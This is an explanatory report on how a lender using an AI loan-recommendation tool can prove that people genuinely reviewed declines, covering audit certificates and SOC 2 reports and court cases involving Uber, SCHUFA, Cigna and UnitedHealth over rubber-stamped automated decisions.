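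The customer's controls, which accountants call complementary user entity controls, are the easiest part of the report to overlook. The provider might assume that its customers remove the accounts of departing staff and check every recommendation before acting on it. If so, the lender is responsible for human review, and the accountant has not tested that review. The lender should copy each of these assumptions into its own list of controls, with an owner and evidence for each.

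### What the provider's certificate settles

Suppose the provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid, comes from an accredited certifier and names the loan tool.

| Question | What the certificate settles | What the lender must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider govern its AI in an organised way? | Yes, for the named product, as far as the auditors sampled | That the certificate is current and the scope fits |
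| Did the tool change during the quarter? | The provider has a process for managing changes | A dated list of versions that matches the log |
| Did staff use the tool only for personal loans? | Nothing | Access lists, refusal tests and the comparison of recommendations with letters |
| Did a person review every recommended decline? | Nothing | A review record for each decline letter |
| Would the reviewers notice a wrong recommendation? | Nothing | Results from planted errors and blind second decisions |

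The certificate also doesn't satisfy the lender's legal duties. Teleport's auditor, who has an interest in promoting the standard, writes that it does not make a company compliant with the EU AI Act. Once the Act's duties for deployers apply to credit tools, a lender they cover will have to meet them itself.

If the lender earned its own certificate, with personal lending in scope and A.9.2 to A.9.4 in its statement of applicability, an auditor would look at the lender's staff and records. That certificate would be much more relevant than the provider's, though the auditor would still read only a few of the reviews.

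### The case for certificates

A provider with 200 customers can't let each of them inspect its offices, and most of them wouldn't know what to look for. One audit can cover the questions they have in common. Teleport's auditor reports that having a certificate shortens difficult conversations with prospective customers. For a small lender, a certificate may be the only affordable evidence of how the provider builds and changes the tool, since the lender can't see the provider's records.

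Certification audits can also be repeated. A company that expects the auditors back next year has a reason to keep reviewing access, and a new auditor can check whether last year's problems remain. A common standard also lets a buyer compare two providers on the same subjects, if their scopes are similar. If one certificate covers a whole company and the other covers a single product, the buyer learns little from knowing that both companies passed.

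The audited company usually pays for the audit, and it may prefer a cheap and quick one. The AICPA has become concerned about this in SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes accounting firms that rely too heavily on outside compliance software and produce identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes for different clients. The AICPA has told accountants who review other firms' work to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, when they see warning signs. A lender with reports from the same firm on several providers can make the same comparison. If the risk assessment for its loan tool matches the one for its payroll software word for word, the accountant probably gave little thought to the risks specific to lending.

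None of these documents shows the lender's own customers, such as the bank that buys its loans, whether people really reviewed the declines. The lender could hire an accountant to perform agreed-upon procedures, a service Sensiba offers for testing AI models. The accountant carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the result of each without giving an overall opinion. The lender might ask her to match all 3,000 recommended declines to review records and letters, repeat the refusal tests for business loans and marketing, and recount the planted errors that the reviewers caught. The bank would receive the number of failures in each check and could decide whether that was acceptable.

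## Court rulings and lawsuits over whether humans really reviewed

A rejected applicant could sue the lender, arguing that nobody had read her application. The lender would then have to defend its reviews in court while her lawyers searched its records for weaknesses. Companies have faced this argument over drivers' accounts, credit scores and health insurance, but few of the cases have reached a ruling on what the reviewers did.

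| Dispute | Stage | Did anyone decide whether people really reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, closed driver accounts | Appeal ruling, April 2023 | Yes. The court accepted human involvement for one driver and rejected it for three |
| Uber, regulator's fine | Fine of August 2026, which Uber has appealed | The regulator found no human involvement, but no court has given a final decision |
| SCHUFA, credit scores | EU court ruling, December 2023 | No. The court interpreted the law and sent the case back to a German court |
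| Cigna, PxDx | Evidence-gathering, August 2026 | No |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | Ruling of February 2025 that let some claims continue | No |

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud argued that no person had really decided their cases. Uber's software applies dozens of rules to drivers' data and flags possible fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the Dutch courts that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

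Uber won on this point at first. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, Uber closed an account only after two employees unanimously decided to. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled differently for three of the four drivers because it was not convinced that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers).

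Uber had left several gaps in its evidence:

- It did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers.
- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, according to a passage of the ruling in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.
- The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before a final decision, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports.

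Two reviewers, written protocols and a unanimous vote would look good in an audit of design, but Uber lacked evidence of operation, meaning evidence of what its staff had done in these three cases. Uber's failure to show what difference the employees had made was enough for the court, which did not need to find that they had never opened the files.

Uber said that it had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made real human involvement plausible enough. The interview doesn't prove that the interviewer had the authority to keep the account open. But an interview can reveal facts that the software lacks, and the driver could have contradicted a false claim about it. The lender's reviewers create similar evidence whenever they ask an applicant for a missing payslip.

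### The duty to explain the algorithm

Because the court considered three of the decisions solely automated, Uber also had to explain to the drivers affected how the automation worked. In a linked case, the court ordered Ola Cabs to explain its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles. Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could describe the factors they considered and their weight at an aggregate level.

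*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises the Dutch court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. People may also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part but a person makes the final decision, and the Austrian data protection authority granted one in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch court's narrower reading, a company that proves genuine human review avoids this duty to explain its algorithm, which gives companies another reason to say that people make the decisions.

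Describing the human review of a decision does not replace explaining the decision. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers. Uber had supplied only further information about its human review, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU. The penalties were growing by €4,000 a day. The court accepted Uber's explanation to another driver, which described an automated rule that compared his completed rides with the cancelled rides for which he had collected a fee.

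### Suspensions that came before any review

The Dutch regulator's fine of nearly €825 million concerns other decisions by Uber, made between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to inflate fares. The regulator also found that the systems suspended drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed.

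The regulator says that computers permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, while Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud.

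Uber reportedly defended the temporary suspensions by saying they were usually brief. But CNIL notes that drivers can't earn money from rides while their accounts are blocked. A review that begins after the block is therefore too late to prevent that loss, like one that begins after a decline letter has been sent.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the score to lenders. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court (the CJEU), began when an applicant with a poor score asked SCHUFA for more information. SCHUFA described only the basics of how its system worked and treated the rest as a trade secret. The applicant complained to the data protection authority without success, then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated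 decision.

SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to applicants came from the lenders' independent decisions. National Law Review reports that the CJEU rejected this argument, holding that a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The German court had told the CJEU that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which hadn't calculated the score and usually couldn't explain it. The court's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions do not bind it, had similarly argued that the score tends to "predetermine" the lender's decision, which leaves the lender's part in the process purely formal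 (quoted in Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

Biber also discusses an earlier Dutch case in which an output had consequences before any official acted on it. SyRI, a government system, produced reports on people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, although it had no legal effect. The court struck down the system's legal basis on human rights grounds and left open whether the reports were automated decisions under the GDPR.

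After the CJEU's ruling, the SCHUFA case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. The CJEU's interpretation of "decision" matters to other companies because courts throughout the EU have to follow it.

A company whose staff review cases after a tool has scored them can't assume that their review counts as the decision. The CJEU set no percentage for "draws strongly". If the lender's reviewers confirm 99% of the recommended declines, an outsider sees much the same pattern as in the SCHUFA case, though a low override rate doesn't prove that the reviewers relied on the tool.

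The lender's best answer would be evidence of what its reviewers decide without the tool. In its mixed sessions, reviewers who hadn't seen the recommendation declined 270 of the 300 applicants anyway, which suggests that most of the declines don't depend on it. An opponent would ask about the 28 decisions that reviewers changed after seeing the recommendation. For an individual applicant, the record of her own review matters more than either number.

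The ruling also affects who has to comply. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* (Boardman and Lölfing) explains that a credit agency makes automated decisions when it creates scores on which lenders rely heavily. SCHUFA calculated its scores as part of its own business. If a provider only runs a tool on a lender's behalf, the lender would probably remain responsible, although the CJEU did not rule on that arrangement.

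The lender should also check its other inputs. Its credit bureau report may contain a score. A rule to decline everyone below a certain score would make the lender's situation similar to the SCHUFA case, even if its reviewers read the rest of the file carefully.

### Cigna and the average of 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna checks claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

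At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 denials, which would be very hard to reconcile with reading each patient's file. The average is a journalist's figure, though, and no court has tested how it was measured.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", and that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. If they can prove that Cigna made this promise, its reviews will be judged against it, whatever data protection law might require.

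Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It has also said publicly that PxDx checks claims after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The timing affects the kind of harm to patients, who can still be left with the bill, but not whether a doctor reviewed the claim. The label "algorithm" also matters little to that question, since a doctor can approve a simple list of mismatched codes without reading a single file.

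A better defence would be that some claims don't need a doctor's judgement. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's history may not change the decision. The UK regulator made a similar allowance for employers that filter out applicants without the right to work. This defence could help Cigna if PxDx applied fixed limits on coverage rather than deciding what was medically necessary for a patient.

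On 31 March 2025, the judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California partly granted Cigna's request to dismiss the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he allowed them to amend those claims. According to Cigna's answer, he also dismissed three plaintiffs' claims under another part of the federal law on employee benefits and under California's unfair competition law.

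On a motion to dismiss, a US judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Some of the allegations passed that test, so the case continued, but neither side can cite this order as a finding about the reviews.

By August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked for more time, named only two plaintiffs. The existing schedule gave witnesses until 30 September to finish giving evidence about the facts. The parties had not finished arguing over whether the case could go ahead as a class action on behalf of other patients.

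### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that doctors signed without reading. The families suing UnitedHealth, another US health insurer, allege that staff looked at patients' cases but were under pressure to follow a forecast.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on data about similar patients. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which the families filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted stay was over, even if the patient's own doctors advised more care. It also alleges that the company told employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction and disciplined those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need,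 and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The allegation about the 1% target is the most important one for human review. An employee who must stay that close to a forecast has no real authority to reject it, whatever her qualifications. The families could prove the allegation with a written instruction or a performance review, and UnitedHealth could respond with a list of cases where staff extended care well beyond the prediction.

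The complaint's best-known figure is weaker. The families allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten denials are reversed when patients appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among the rest could be far lower than 90%. It could still be large, since many patients in nursing care are too ill to appeal.

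In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and did not mention AI. As in the Cigna case, the judge ruled only on the allegations and did not decide what role nH Predict had played. In light of these two cases, the lender should check its own letters and loan terms, because a sentence such as "a member of our team decides every application" would be false for its 9,000 automatic approvals.

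### Who has to prove what

In the American cases, the patients carry the burden of proof. They need only plausible allegations to get past a motion to dismiss, but to win they must show that the company probably didn't review claims as it had promised. The company has most of the evidence, so the patients rely heavily on discovery to get it. This is the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant records.

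In Europe, more of the burden falls on the company. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever relies on a fact to prove it, unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. Zwenneblog (2023), a set of lecture slides from Leiden, asks whether one of the April 2023 rulings partly reversed this burden of proof.

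The ruling on the closed accounts probably doesn't need such an explanation. Only Uber had a way of knowing what happened in an office in Kraków, so a court could reasonably expect it to provide details and disbelieve a general assurance without them. Uber had to do more than deny the drivers' claim, even if the drivers still had the formal burden of proof.

For the lender, a missing review record would therefore be riskier in a European court than in an American one, where it might leave the applicant without enough evidence. But a US company has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

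### When the records reach the other side

An applicant in the EU may get part of her file without going to court, because a reviewer's notes about her income are her personal data and she can normally ask for a copy. The Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose internal profiles and performance tags on their drivers, so the lender's reviewers should expect applicants to read what they write.

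Companies can keep some information confidential, but calling it secret is not enough. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, another case about credit scoring, the CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person scored may see. In the Cigna case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) approved rules for handling confidential material. Such an order can keep documents from the public, but the opposing lawyers can still read them.

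The records the lender kept to prove its reviews could also be used as evidence against it. Suppose it defends the decline of 14 August with the full record, which shows 14 minutes of work and the correct calculation. The applicant's lawyer requests all of reviewer 4's records from that week and finds 60 declines that she confirmed in under 30 seconds each. The full record still supports the decision about this applicant, but the lender can no longer claim that its reviewers read every file. If it had kept only click records, it would have had little evidence to show the court for either the decision or that claim.

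Test results carry a similar risk. When the lender planted errors to test its reviewers, they missed eight of the 15 cases with a missing page. An applicant who was turned down because a page was missing from her file could use that result to argue that the lender knew about the weakness. A cautious lawyer might advise the lender not to test its reviewers. The lender would then be in Uber's position, with a description of its process but no figures on how it worked.

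The lender would do better to act on the result and keep a record of what it did. If it changed the screen in October to warn reviewers about missing pages, and then found that they caught 14 of 15 such errors, it could show a court both the problem and the correction. It would also have to reopen earlier declines with missing pages, because a court is unlikely to be satisfied if the lender fixed the screen but left the affected applicants without a loan.
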